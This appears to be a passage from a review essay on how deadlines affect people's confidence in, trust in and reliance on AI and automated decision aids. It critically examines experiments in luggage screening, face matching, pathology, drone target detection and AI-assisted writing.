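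Trust also appeared to rise during the experiment, but the two questionnaires used different statements to measure it. In the first, 6 of 30 students (20%) agreed with "In general, I trust AI agents". In the second, 21 of 30 (70%) agreed with "I trust this particular AI agent". Sixteen students agreed only with the second statement, and one only with the first. A student can be undecided about AI agents in general, which include agents that handle money or medical records, and still trust one to play Pac-Man. Of the fifteen students who were neutral on the general statement, ten agreed with the specific one and four disagreed. People may find it easier to take a side on a specific question than on a vague one.

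The students' views on the possible elements of trust changed much less. Agreement that the agent was easy to use, dependable, predictable, transparent and in line with their intentions changed by at most 13 points. Shajari and colleagues suggest that they may have picked the wrong elements, or that existing lists don't capture what causes trust. The change of subject between the questionnaires may also have contributed, although it applied to the questions about these elements too.

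We also can't tell whether the students trusted the agent too much or too little. Shajari and colleagues describe it as "reasonably trained", but they did not vary its reliability or compare the trust ratings with how well it played.

The students' answers about letting the agent play alone are weak evidence against the hypothesis that reliance depends on the gap between trust and self-confidence. Those who played the timed round first ended with about as much trust as the others and, by their own account, less self-confidence than before. If the hypothesis were right, they should have been more willing to let the agent play alone, but 12 of those 15 rejected the idea, compared with 10 of the 15 others. The evidence is weak because people may want to take part in a game for fun, even if they think they contribute little.

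### Confidence in hurried answers

Shajari and colleagues asked people about their self-confidence at the end of the game. They contrast this with the work of Li and colleagues, who asked people how sure they were of each answer. Researchers have studied this second kind of confidence under time pressure for much longer, mostly without AI.

In a study by Van der Vegt and colleagues, medical students and clinicians who searched the literature against a countdown were much less confident in their answers when they felt rushed. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every answer, and the ratings were 46% higher when they felt little time pressure than when they felt a lot. Much of the difference was justified, since they got 65% of the questions right when they felt little pressure and 41% when they felt a lot. Before searching, they had answered the same questions from memory and got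 36% and 31% right, so the search helped them far more when they didn't feel rushed. When they felt a lot of pressure, they also more often abandoned a right answer for a wrong one.

But "high" and "low" pressure in these figures refer to the pressure participants reported, not to the time limits of three, six or nine minutes. Failing to find an answer could use up someone's time and leave them unsure, producing both the sense of pressure and the low confidence whatever the limit. Participants' confidence before the search did not differ reliably between the pressure levels, which makes it less likely that they simply felt rushed on questions they already doubted they could answer. Comparing confidence across the allotted times would isolate the effect of the deadline.

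Laboratory studies of quick visual judgments impose the deadline directly. In *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994), ten graduate students judged which of two short lines was nearer to a central marker, or which was farther from it. Five had to respond within 450 milliseconds and lost money when they were late. The other five had no deadline, and won a cent for each right answer and lost a cent for each wrong one. After each response, the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A rating of 50 meant a guess, and anything lower meant they thought they had made a mistake. The table covers responses rated 50 or higher.

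| | No deadline | 450 ms deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pairs | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean confidence, all pairs | 86.2% | 81.5% |
| Correct, hardest pairs | 79.6% | 61.7% |
| Mean confidence, hardest pairs | 78.3% | 74.7% |

These results suggest that a deadline makes people worse at the task without making them much less confident. Accuracy was 14.5 points lower with the deadline, but confidence was only 4.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of five. Students without the deadline were underconfident by about 5 points, while those with it were overconfident by about 5, or 13 on the hardest pairs.

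The table leaves out trials on which students thought they had made a mistake. Baranski and Petrusic's counts imply that these were about 18% of trials with the deadline and about 2% without it. If they were included, mean confidence would be at most about 76% with the deadline and at least 84% without. Some of the mistakes were probably slips, in which a student knew the answer but pressed the wrong button. So the hurried students noticed many of their errors, and the finding that their confidence held up applies only to answers they still thought were right.

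Their ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones better than those of the unhurried students. When they said they were guessing, they were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. Baranski and Petrusic suggest that making many errors, and being told about each one, kept the students alert to the possibility of error. People can also keep judging an answer after giving it. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, 32 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with instructions sometimes to be fast and sometimes to be accurate. The instructions affected measures that treat confidence as fixed at the moment of choice, but not measures that account for how it develops over time.

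Baranski and Petrusic note that in earlier experiments, confidence was lower under speed stress only when the same people worked under both conditions in one session. People who work under only one condition seem to adapt the confidence scale to it, so that "90% sure" comes to mean sure for a rushed answer. The students in the Pac-Man experiment worked under both conditions within a few minutes, which is when a drop in confidence is most likely to appear. A passport officer who always has a queue may report high confidence all day but be less accurate than they would be without a queue.

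Even a generous time limit can lower people's confidence. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) gave people Raven's matrices, puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a pattern, under three time conditions. When the limit left everyone enough time to finish comfortably, people still sped up from the first puzzle, and more than they needed to. Time pressure lowered their accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation, made them less confident and led them to use poorer strategies. One explanation Gonthier discusses is that people with a time limit settle for less evidence before they answer, which gives them good reason to be less sure.

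Time pressure had no detectable effect on nurses' average confidence in a simulated emergency room, but it raised their confidence on easy cases and lowered it on difficult ones. In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012) had 63 student nurses and 34 experienced nurses judge whether a computerised mannequin's vital signs indicated a risk of a critical event, such as cardiac arrest. The nurses had 20 seconds for each of the first 12 cases and no limit for the other 13. The time limit had no detectable effect on their accuracy either.

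Twenty seconds may be ample for reading five vital signs, so the nurses may have been under little time pressure. The timed cases also always came first, so practice, tiredness and differences between the cases could all have affected the comparison. Still, the Pac-Man players who lost self-confidence also started with a deadline, yet the nurses' average confidence was no lower under the time limit. Unlike the players, the nurses were rating single judgments of a kind they had trained for. The experienced nurses were also more confident in their answers than the students (80% against 73%) but no more accurate, so long experience can raise confidence more than a 20-second limit lowers it.

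Fewer figures exist for hurried decisions with AI advice. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* describes a test of workplace decisions in which some scenarios involved time pressure. In those scenarios, people were right 46% of the time and their mean confidence was 57%, compared with 47.5% and 61.5% over the whole test. People were a little less overconfident in the scenarios with time pressure, but those scenarios also differed in other ways, and according to the paper, these comparisons should not be read as effects of time pressure.

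### What AI access does without added urgency

An AI can also change how sure people are without time pressure, and by much more than the deadlines above. The clearest case is *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also see advice from a language model, and the researchers had picked questions that this model almost always got wrong.

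In one experiment, 812 people rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For half of them, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents and declining cost nothing.

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

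Without the AI, people's average confidence was close to their accuracy. With it, they were far more confident and right much less often. Money made them consult the AI slightly less and answer more accurately, but it did not significantly lower their confidence. Because the advice was wrong by design, these results show how far confidence can exceed accuracy, but not how overconfident people are with an AI that is usually right.

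The confidence result also comes from this experiment alone. People without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions in the first two experiments, but only 17% in this one. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking about confidence had encouraged people to guess, and they stopped asking about it in later experiments. None of the five experiments compared hurried with unhurried answers, but Marcoccia and colleagues cite chatbot experiments by Shaw and Nave that included time pressure. People in those experiments who consulted an AI that gave wrong answers became less accurate and more confident, and time pressure did not eliminate this effect.

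The question was "How confident are you about your answer?", and many of the answers came from the AI. Someone who copies an answer from the AI and gives it a high rating, such as 76, may be expressing trust in the AI rather than self-confidence.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, measured self-confidence and trust separately. They had 302 people write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words within 30 minutes, with help from the language model GPT-4.1. Before each new request to the model, and again at the end, the writers used scales from 1 to 7 to rate their confidence that they could complete the task on their own (a measure of self-efficacy) and their trust in the model's support.

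Self-efficacy fell by 0.115 points per exchange on average, and trust rose by 0.111. Over a typical session of four or five exchanges, each changed by about half a point. Most writers stayed fairly steady, but 83 lost two or more points of self-efficacy, while only 12 gained that much. Park and colleagues' explanation is that each polished paragraph from the model looks like proof of its ability and makes the writer's own efforts seem slow, while little in the session shows writers that they could have managed alone.

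The writers whose self-efficacy fell asked the model for direct edits more often than those whose self-efficacy held steady, and their essays shared more wording with its output. Those who lost self-efficacy and then regained it asked for feedback on their own drafts more often than those who never regained it. Having a model rewrite their sentences may make writers doubt themselves, but self-doubt may also make them prefer rewrites.

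The way Park and colleagues measured these changes exaggerates the contrast between losses and gains. Self-efficacy started at about 6 out of 7 on average, so most writers' ratings could fall by two points but not rise by two. The first rating was also about academic writing in general, while the later ones were about this particular essay. The Pac-Man questionnaires changed subject in a similar way.

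The study also can't show how much of the decline the AI caused, because no group wrote without it. Time pressure may also have contributed, since every exchange brought the writers closer to the 30-minute limit. A person with eight minutes left may doubt that they can finish alone just because the time is too short. Half of the writers finished within about 23 minutes, so the limit probably put little pressure on many of them. But everyone had the same limit, so the study can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of the AI.

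Writers who trusted the model more also tended to rate themselves higher, and their self-efficacy fell more slowly. This suggests that trust in the AI was not replacing their confidence in themselves.

### How decision confidence can rise while self-efficacy falls

Marcoccia and colleagues found that access to an AI made people more confident in their decisions, while Park and colleagues found that people's self-efficacy, or confidence in their own ability, fell as they worked with an AI. These findings are compatible because the AI often supplied the answers that people were more confident about in the first study.

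However, self-efficacy and decision confidence are related. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* explains that people judge their confidence in a decision using the evidence in front of them, their general beliefs about their ability, and their record so far. Lower self-efficacy should therefore reduce decision confidence somewhat, but support from an AI can more than offset this.

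Suppose a person judges 100 cases, each with two possible answers. They believe they are right 80% of the time but are actually right 65% of the time. They then see the answers of an AI that they know is right 85% of the time and whose errors are independent of theirs. The person and the AI will both be right on about 55 cases and both wrong on about 5. They will disagree on the other 40, and the AI will be right on about 30 of those.

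If the person takes the AI's answer whenever the two disagree, they finish with 85 right answers, so they can justifiably be 85% confident in their final answers on average, up from the 80% they would have reported alone. But someone who was right 80% of the time would disagree with this AI on only 29 cases. Forty disagreements are a sign that the person is less able than they thought, and enough such evidence should lower their self-efficacy toward 65%. It is therefore correct for their decision confidence to rise, their self-efficacy to fall and their trust to stay at 85%. With an AI as poor as the one in the film experiments, the rise in decision confidence would be a mistake.

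A deadline makes the disagreements harder to interpret. The person might be right 80% of the time when unhurried and 65% of the time when rushed. In a rushed session, they would again see about 40 disagreements in 100 cases. They can keep believing in their unhurried ability if they attribute this to the deadline, but otherwise they will conclude that they are worse at the task than they are. Someone who has already worked with the same AI without a deadline, and disagreed with it on about 29 cases in 100, has good reason to blame the deadline, while someone who starts under a deadline has no such comparison.

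Something similar may have happened in the Pac-Man experiment, where the students could judge their advice by how the game went. That would explain why only those who started with the deadline reported losing self-confidence, and it would be a reason to let people practise before they face deadlines. The explanation is imperfect, because those students could make the comparison in the second round and still reported the loss afterwards. It is also unclear from their answers whether they doubted their ability to advise an agent within five seconds or to advise it at all.

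## Do people follow an AI more when time is short?

When a deadline makes people less accurate, they should usually follow a reliable AI more often, and in most experiments they do. The exceptions suggest that the effect depends on whether people lack time to examine the case themselves, to consider the advice, or to ask for it. Many of these experiments used simple automated aids rather than modern AI systems, so the researchers could set how often the advice was right.

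### Finding targets in drone images

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People relied on the aid more under time pressure, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

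*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller in which rushed people tended to comply with a highly reliable aid and matched or beat its performance. People with plenty of time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it would have done alone.

Overruling an accurate aid often lowers accuracy because the aid makes few mistakes to correct. Suppose the only answers are "target" and "no target", and the aid is right on 95 of 100 images. Someone who overrules it 20 times can correct at most 5 mistakes, so they turn at least 15 right answers into wrong ones and finish with no more than 85 right. If the aid is right on only 70 images, all 20 changes could be corrections, and a person too rushed to check the aid's answers loses the chance to make them.

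Someone who always follows the aid gets the same score as the aid. A person can beat that score only by sometimes overruling the aid and being right in more than half of those cases. So the rushed people who beat the aid were probably still using some judgment of their own.

Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when the targets were easy. People can spot an easy target even in a hurry, so they gain less from following the aid.

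People who get used to following an aid under time pressure can keep following it when they have more time. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, gave 72 students an aid that was right 95% of the time. The students completed two sessions, each with or without time pressure, in all four combinations. Those who started under time pressure did equally well in the second session whether or not they still had to hurry. They had found that following the aid worked well, and they kept doing so when they had time to overrule it. With a less accurate aid, this habit could keep causing errors after the time pressure ended, but the experiment didn't test that.

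This also matters for experiments that test the same people with and without time pressure. If the hurried trials come first, people may carry the habit over to the unhurried ones, which would make the effect of time pressure look smaller than it is.

The simplest explanation for the extra reliance is that rushed people have less evidence of their own. When the answer is a number, we can calculate how much difference this should make. If the person's and the AI's estimates are both right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the AI's figure a weight of

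W = V_P / (V_P + V_AI)

where V_P is the variance of the person's estimates and V_AI is the variance of the AI's. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. If 0.48 was the right weight for unhurried participants, 0.54 would be right if time pressure raised the variance of their own estimates by about 27%. When people gather evidence at a steady rate, losing about a fifth of their time would have that effect.

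### Screening luggage and medical images

In other experiments, people did not make up for having less time by following the aid more. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Participants worked without an aid, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one.

In one experiment, the advice came before people inspected the image, and time pressure worsened their performance with or without an aid. In the other, the advice came after the inspection but before the final decision, and time pressure hurt only the people working alone. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have.

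Advice that comes after a hurried inspection acts as a second opinion, which can correct what the person overlooked. The time limit applied to the inspection, so people may also have had enough time to consider the advice. When the advice came first, they apparently did not follow it enough to make up for what they missed. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid reduces the harm of time pressure only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment. However, they tested the two orders in separate experiments, so other differences between those experiments could have contributed to the results.

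In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) recorded how much of each image 45 novices searched when looking for guns and knives. Participants had either five or ten seconds per bag. They saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then only the part inside a small window that they moved with the mouse. In half of the experiment, an aid that was right 85% of the time showed a green or red signal before each image.

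Participants with ten seconds were right on 90.4% of the bags, and those with five seconds were right on 83.7%. The aid did not narrow this gap. It lowered overall accuracy from 88.3% to 86.3%, and Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that rushed participants relied on it more.

They suggest several reasons why their result differs from Rice's. The earlier experiments used much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and the aid was only moderately reliable. The response times support the point about time limits. Participants given ten seconds took an average of about 6.5 seconds to clear a safe bag correctly and 3.1 seconds to spot a threat. A five-second limit is therefore about 23% shorter than the average time for a safe bag, but longer than the average time for a threat.

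Rieger and colleagues also argue that it made sense for participants not to rely too much on this aid. This argument is more convincing for the unhurried group, which scored 2.81 on a measure of how well someone can tell dangerous bags from safe ones. The aid scored 2.59 and the rushed group 1.96. The rushed participants therefore had good reason to rely on the aid more than the unhurried group, but there was no sign that they did.

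The best way to use this aid was to accept its green signals and check its red ones, which would have saved time with little loss of accuracy. In every 60 bags, it raised eight false alarms and missed one threat, so 22 of its 23 green signals were right but only 29 of its 37 red ones were. People searched safe bags less thoroughly when they had the aid, which suggests that they put some faith in the green signals, but the reduction was similar under both time limits.

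In a later study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in simulated medical images, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made people working alone worse at telling whether a target was present, but the aid did protect people from this effect. The result was the same whether the time limit changed from trial to trial or stayed the same for a whole block of trials.

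Participants searched less under time pressure, and they also searched less when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that people followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. Time pressure forces people to search less anyway, so the reduction that came with the aid is better evidence for this. But at either level of time pressure, people with the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they can't have followed it every time. They seem to have checked too little to catch its mistakes reliably, while overruling some of its correct advice.

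### Serving a queue of customers

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) put people under time pressure with a queue of simulated customers who each wanted a joke recommendation. Participants saw how a customer had rated four jokes, then chose one of eight others to recommend. An algorithm could make the choice for them, but they saw its suggestion only if they clicked a button. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

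The experiment had five rounds of five minutes each. Snyder and colleagues told one group, which had a high load and a good algorithm, that a new customer would arrive every eight seconds on average. Participants earned more when customers liked the joke and when they received it quickly, counting time in line. They earned nothing for customers still waiting at the end of a round.

Someone who takes 12 seconds per customer can serve at most 25 people in a round, but about 37 arrive. When five others are waiting, one more second of thought delays six customers.

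In *Algorithm Reliance*, participants were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when they had a high load, and also when the algorithm was better. Those with the better algorithm made better recommendations than people without one, while those with the worse algorithm made slightly worse recommendations. Participants served customers faster than people without an algorithm only when they had both a high load and the better algorithm, although everyone would have gained from working faster.

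People can follow advice without following it quickly. A worker can compare the suggestion with the other seven jokes and accept it after as much thought as they would have needed alone. Snyder told the university that "workers have to trust an algorithm to take its advice quickly". Participants with a high load and the better algorithm worked especially fast in the later rounds, as they increasingly accepted its suggestions by default.

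Experience may explain part of the effect of load. In an earlier working paper, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), Snyder and colleagues report that the effect grew over time because busy participants had more chances to use the algorithm and get feedback on it. A participant who serves 30 customers in a round sees the results of twice as many recommendations as one who serves 15. Comparing participants after the same number of customers, rather than the same number of minutes, would help separate the effects of hurry and practice. Rice's students may have learned to follow their aid in a similar way.

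### Too little time to consider the advice

Time pressure can also make people follow an AI less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) set separate time limits for people's first and final answers on tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects.

People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task. People tended to keep their first answers.

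If someone estimates that there are 40 objects and the AI's answer is 55, they have to decide whether to recount, compromise or switch. Keeping their estimate takes no further thought, so they will probably do that if time runs out. Someone who has not yet formed an opinion when the advice appears will probably accept it under the same pressure, because that takes the least effort.

Perhaps people in a hurry choose whichever answer takes the least effort. This would explain why Cao and colleagues found that people followed the AI less when they had less time to decide, while a long queue made people follow the algorithm more in the joke experiment. In that experiment, clicking the button also entered the algorithm's choice as the participant's selection, so rejecting it took an extra step.

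The explanation does not fit every result. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people answered alone before they saw the AI's answer, so keeping their own would have taken the least effort. Yet the advice improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces most briefly, perhaps because they then had the least evidence of their own. When the advice came before the luggage inspection, accepting it would have been easy, yet people did worse under time pressure whether or not they had an aid. The explanation also does not follow from the general idea that people under stress think less. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) explains that demanding conditions leave people fewer mental resources for deciding whether to rely on automation, so they are likely to go by intuition. But intuition might favour either the machine's answer or their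 own.

Military decisions about whether to attack would be an important test, but the main experiment on them doesn't settle whether people rely on an AI more when time is short. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators. They had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation, which came after they had reviewed the scenario.

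Participants attacked 96% of the time in scenarios where an attack was clearly justified and 2% of the time where it was clearly wrong. In the morally difficult scenarios, where an attack could harm civilians and holding back could endanger allied troops, they attacked 60% of the time. Scenario type was the only factor that Salatino and colleagues report as affecting how often people attacked.

The researchers expected time pressure to make people rely on the AI too much, but they don't report how often people agreed with it. We can't infer this from the attack rate. Suppose an officer would attack in 60 of 100 difficult scenarios without the AI, and the AI also recommends attacking in 60, though not all the same ones. The officer will attack 60 times whether they always follow the AI or always ignore it.

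Participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69 with it and 75 without it. Time pressure lowered the rating from 73 to 71, and by slightly more in the morally difficult scenarios. Salatino and colleagues see this as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But people can also feel less responsible for a rushed decision because they had too little time to make it well. The researchers also don't report a stronger effect of time pressure when participants had the AI.

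### Deciding whether to ask

When people have to request advice, time pressure can make them ask more often without changing how they use the answer. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) studied people who matched missiles to missions with the help of automation. Participants called on the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

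People may have called the tool more often without handing over more of the decision. A planner who has to finish sooner may run the tool more often as part of the same plan. The time pressure also came near the end of the mission, when participants had more practice with the tool, and that practice may have encouraged them to use it.

Asking an AI for help also takes time, and people misjudge how much. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, tested this with 1,237 people and 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists or summarising an article. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without its help. Another group did the tasks, either alone or with the language model GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page.

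People expected the AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task on average, but expected help from a highly intelligent person to save them only about 17 seconds. The AI actually saved about 26 seconds on the difficult tasks and no detectable time on the easy ones. People accurately predicted how long they would need alone, but working with the AI took almost a minute longer than they expected.

The model took about three seconds to respond. People spent the rest of the time writing requests and dealing with the answers. On a logic problem, they expected the AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer than those who worked alone. Yu and colleagues found that the model's answers to this problem tended to be long and hard to understand.

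The AI did make the work feel easier, lowering effort ratings by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake saved effort for saved time. People who disliked thinking hard expected larger time savings, but experience with AI did not predict how wrong people's estimates were.

People who expect an AI to save them time have a reason to consult it under time pressure, even if they don't trust its accuracy more or feel less confident in themselves. Yu and colleagues set no deadlines, so their study does not show whether people in a hurry expect to save even more time.

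The mistake could still make someone miss a deadline. Suppose someone has two minutes left to do an easy task that would take them 90 seconds alone. If they expect the AI to save the average 68.5 seconds, they will think the task needs only about 20 seconds and may spend the first minute on something else. If they do, and the AI saves no time, they will finish 30 seconds late.

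## Does reliance still follow the AI's reliability when people are rushed?

When people rely more on an AI under time pressure, they may be following more of its right answers, more of its wrong ones, or both. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the marketing professor Gideon Nave describes a good AI system as one that helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. This requires people to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Three experiments varied the time available and recorded right and wrong advice separately. Participants matched faces, estimated how many cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, or solved puzzles with a chatbot.

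### How much discrimination should a deadline cost?

People judge an AI's answer partly by comparing it with their own. When a deadline leaves them with weaker evidence for their own answers, the AI's mistakes are harder to spot, even for people who make the best possible use of its advice.

The earlier model of steadily accumulating evidence shows how large this effect can be. Its imaginary person, who was right 80% of the time after 10 seconds but only 65% after 2, did best by taking the 75% AI's answer whenever they were less than 75% sure of their own. Under the same assumptions, when this person and the AI disagree, they switch to its answer this often:

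| Time | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 66% | 28% |
| 5 s | 77% | 49% |
| 2 s | 91% | 78% |

With 10 seconds, this person usually has strong evidence when they are right and the AI is wrong, so they give up only 28% of those right answers. With 2 seconds, their evidence is seldom strong enough to overrule the AI, and they give up 78%. The gap between the columns shrinks by about two-thirds, even though the person makes the best possible use of the AI at every deadline.

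When rushed people accept more of the AI's errors, the increase is a sign of misuse only if it is larger than their loss of evidence can explain. If they had much less time but still told correct advice from incorrect advice equally well, that would be a little suspicious, because it could mean they hadn't been using their evidence when they had plenty of it.

### Faces seen for two, five or ten seconds

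Hua and colleagues had 129 people judge whether the faces in each of 78 pairs belonged to the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and participants then had unlimited time to answer. They first answered alone, then saw a simulated face recognition system's answer beside their own and answered again without another look at the faces. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system would be right 92.3% of the time. It was wrong on six pairs, two at each viewing time. To make these errors plausible, the researchers chose the six from the pairs that a real system had placed closest to its dividing line between "same" and "different".

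Participants changed their answer on 14.8% of the pairs they saw for 10 seconds and 17.7% of those they saw for 2 seconds. Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance under time pressure. But participants made more mistakes at first when they were rushed, so they would have changed more answers even if they had treated the system the same way.

The question has only two possible answers, so a person can switch to the system's answer only if their first answer was different. Suppose the system is always right and a person switches in half of all disagreements. If 32 of their 100 first answers are wrong, they will switch 16 times. If less viewing time raises the number of wrong answers to 37, they will switch 18 or 19 times, even though they are no more willing to switch when they disagree. Hua and colleagues mention this explanation, and we can use their published averages to estimate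 how much it accounts for.

| | 10 s | 5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers that were wrong | 32.4% | 34.5% | 37.2% |
| Answers changed | 14.8% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Changes per 100 wrong first answers | 46 | 49 | 48 |
| Final answers that were right | 79.8% | 79.3% | 77.6% |

The system was nearly always right, so people disagreed with it about as often as their first answers were wrong. For every 100 wrong first answers, they changed about the same number of answers at every viewing time. At the 10-second rate of 46 per 100, the additional mistakes alone would have raised the share of changed answers to about 17.0% at 2 seconds. This accounts for roughly three-quarters of the increase, and the rest is too small to interpret.

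Whether we count all trials or only disagreements matters even more when we ask if people can tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Hua and colleagues report the number of changes separately for right and wrong verdicts, but combine all viewing times. The number of disagreements in the table is estimated from their accuracy figures.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 9,288 | 774 |
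| First answer disagreed with the system | about 3,070 | about 350 |
| Changed to the system's answer | 1,513 | 138 |
| Changes as a share of all trials | 16% | 18% |
| Changes as a share of disagreements | about 49% | about 40% |

When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its verdict more often if it was right than if it was wrong. As a share of all trials, though, they seem to have switched to wrong verdicts slightly more often than to right ones, because they disagreed with nearly half of the wrong verdicts but only about a third of the right ones and so had more chances to switch to a wrong answer. Only the share of disagreements measures how people responded when they had a choice to make.

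Even by that count, people only weakly distinguished the system's right answers from its wrong ones. What ability they had seems to have come partly from their confidence in their own answers. When people had called their first answer a guess, they deferred to the system in roughly 70% of disagreements, compared with 43% for "probably" and 26% for "definitely". This was sensible, since surer answers were more often right. But even the "definitely" answers were right only 74% of the time, and the participants knew that the system was right 92% of the time. They would have done better to accept every verdict. They kept about 1,550 wrong answers that the system could have corrected, more than ten times the number of right answers they changed to match its mistakes.

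Hua and colleagues predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors when they had seen the faces for less time. When the system was wrong, people's final answers were less accurate than their first answers at every viewing time, and the size of this fall did not differ significantly across viewing times (p = 0.29). The published figures imply a fall of between 15 and 20 percentage points in each condition.

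The result looks different when measured as a share of the right answers people started with. When the system was wrong, people gave up 31% of those answers after a 10-second look, 45% after a 5-second look and 44% after a 2-second look. Everyone who disagrees with a wrong verdict starts out right, so these percentages are also the rates at which people gave way when they disagreed with the system. When the system was right, people gave way in just under half of disagreements at 10 seconds and about half at 2 seconds. The gap between the rates for right and wrong verdicts therefore shrank from about 16 points to about 5.

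If real, this would be a large loss in people's ability to tell the system's right verdicts from its wrong ones, but the evidence is weak. Each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, and in about half of those cases they had made the same mistake as the system, so they had no correct answer to give up. That leaves roughly 100 to 140 useful disagreements per condition, all involving the same six pairs of faces. The calculation was also made after the fact, whereas Hua and colleagues planned their test in advance.

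Even if the loss is real, it wouldn't show that people became careless. After a 2-second look, more of the right first answers will have been lucky guesses, and people have little reason to keep a guess when a system that is right 92% of the time gives a different answer.

The main finding also depended on how hard the task was. In an earlier experiment with an easier face-matching test, Hua and colleagues saw the same pattern, but the effects weren't significant. They suspect participants were already so accurate on their own that the system couldn't help much.

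### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

The pathology experiment that found greater reliance under time pressure appears in more than one paper. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) and *Stuck on Suggestions* both describe 28 participants, out of 31 who started, with the same mix of ages, genders and years of experience. They also describe the same task, number of images and time limit. The two papers evidently analyze the same dataset, so the second does not replicate the first. Their figures differ slightly, with average reliance rising under time pressure from 0.49 to 0.55 in the earlier paper and from 0.48 to 0.54 in the later one.

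The participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both sessions, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still enter an answer after the countdown ended. The AI was a working cell detector that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

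The countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, and from 11.7 to 12.2 points when they had the AI. They therefore had some reason to rely on it more when rushed.

However, the reliance score could rise without the AI having more influence. The score is the absolute change between an expert's two estimates, divided by the sum of that change and the absolute distance between the final estimate and the AI's. Moving away from the AI therefore also counts as reliance. Suppose an expert estimates 40% in the first session and the AI estimates 50%. Two weeks later, the expert ignores the AI, looks again and estimates 30%. The change is 10 points and the remaining distance is 20, so the score is 10/30, or 0.33. Hurried estimates vary more from one session to the next, which could raise the score by itself.

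A second analysis in *Stuck on Suggestions* does take direction into account, by predicting the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports an increase in reliance but doesn't entirely remove the problem. A hurried first estimate is a poorer record of what the expert sees in the image, so it would predict the final estimate less well even if the expert gave the AI no more attention.

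#### What happened when the AI was wrong

The researchers counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because a sample needs that share for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice from the AI. The number was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%).

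By the same test, correct advice fixed an expert's mistake in only 29 cases. The AI therefore brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but it moved them to the wrong side of the threshold more often than to the right side.

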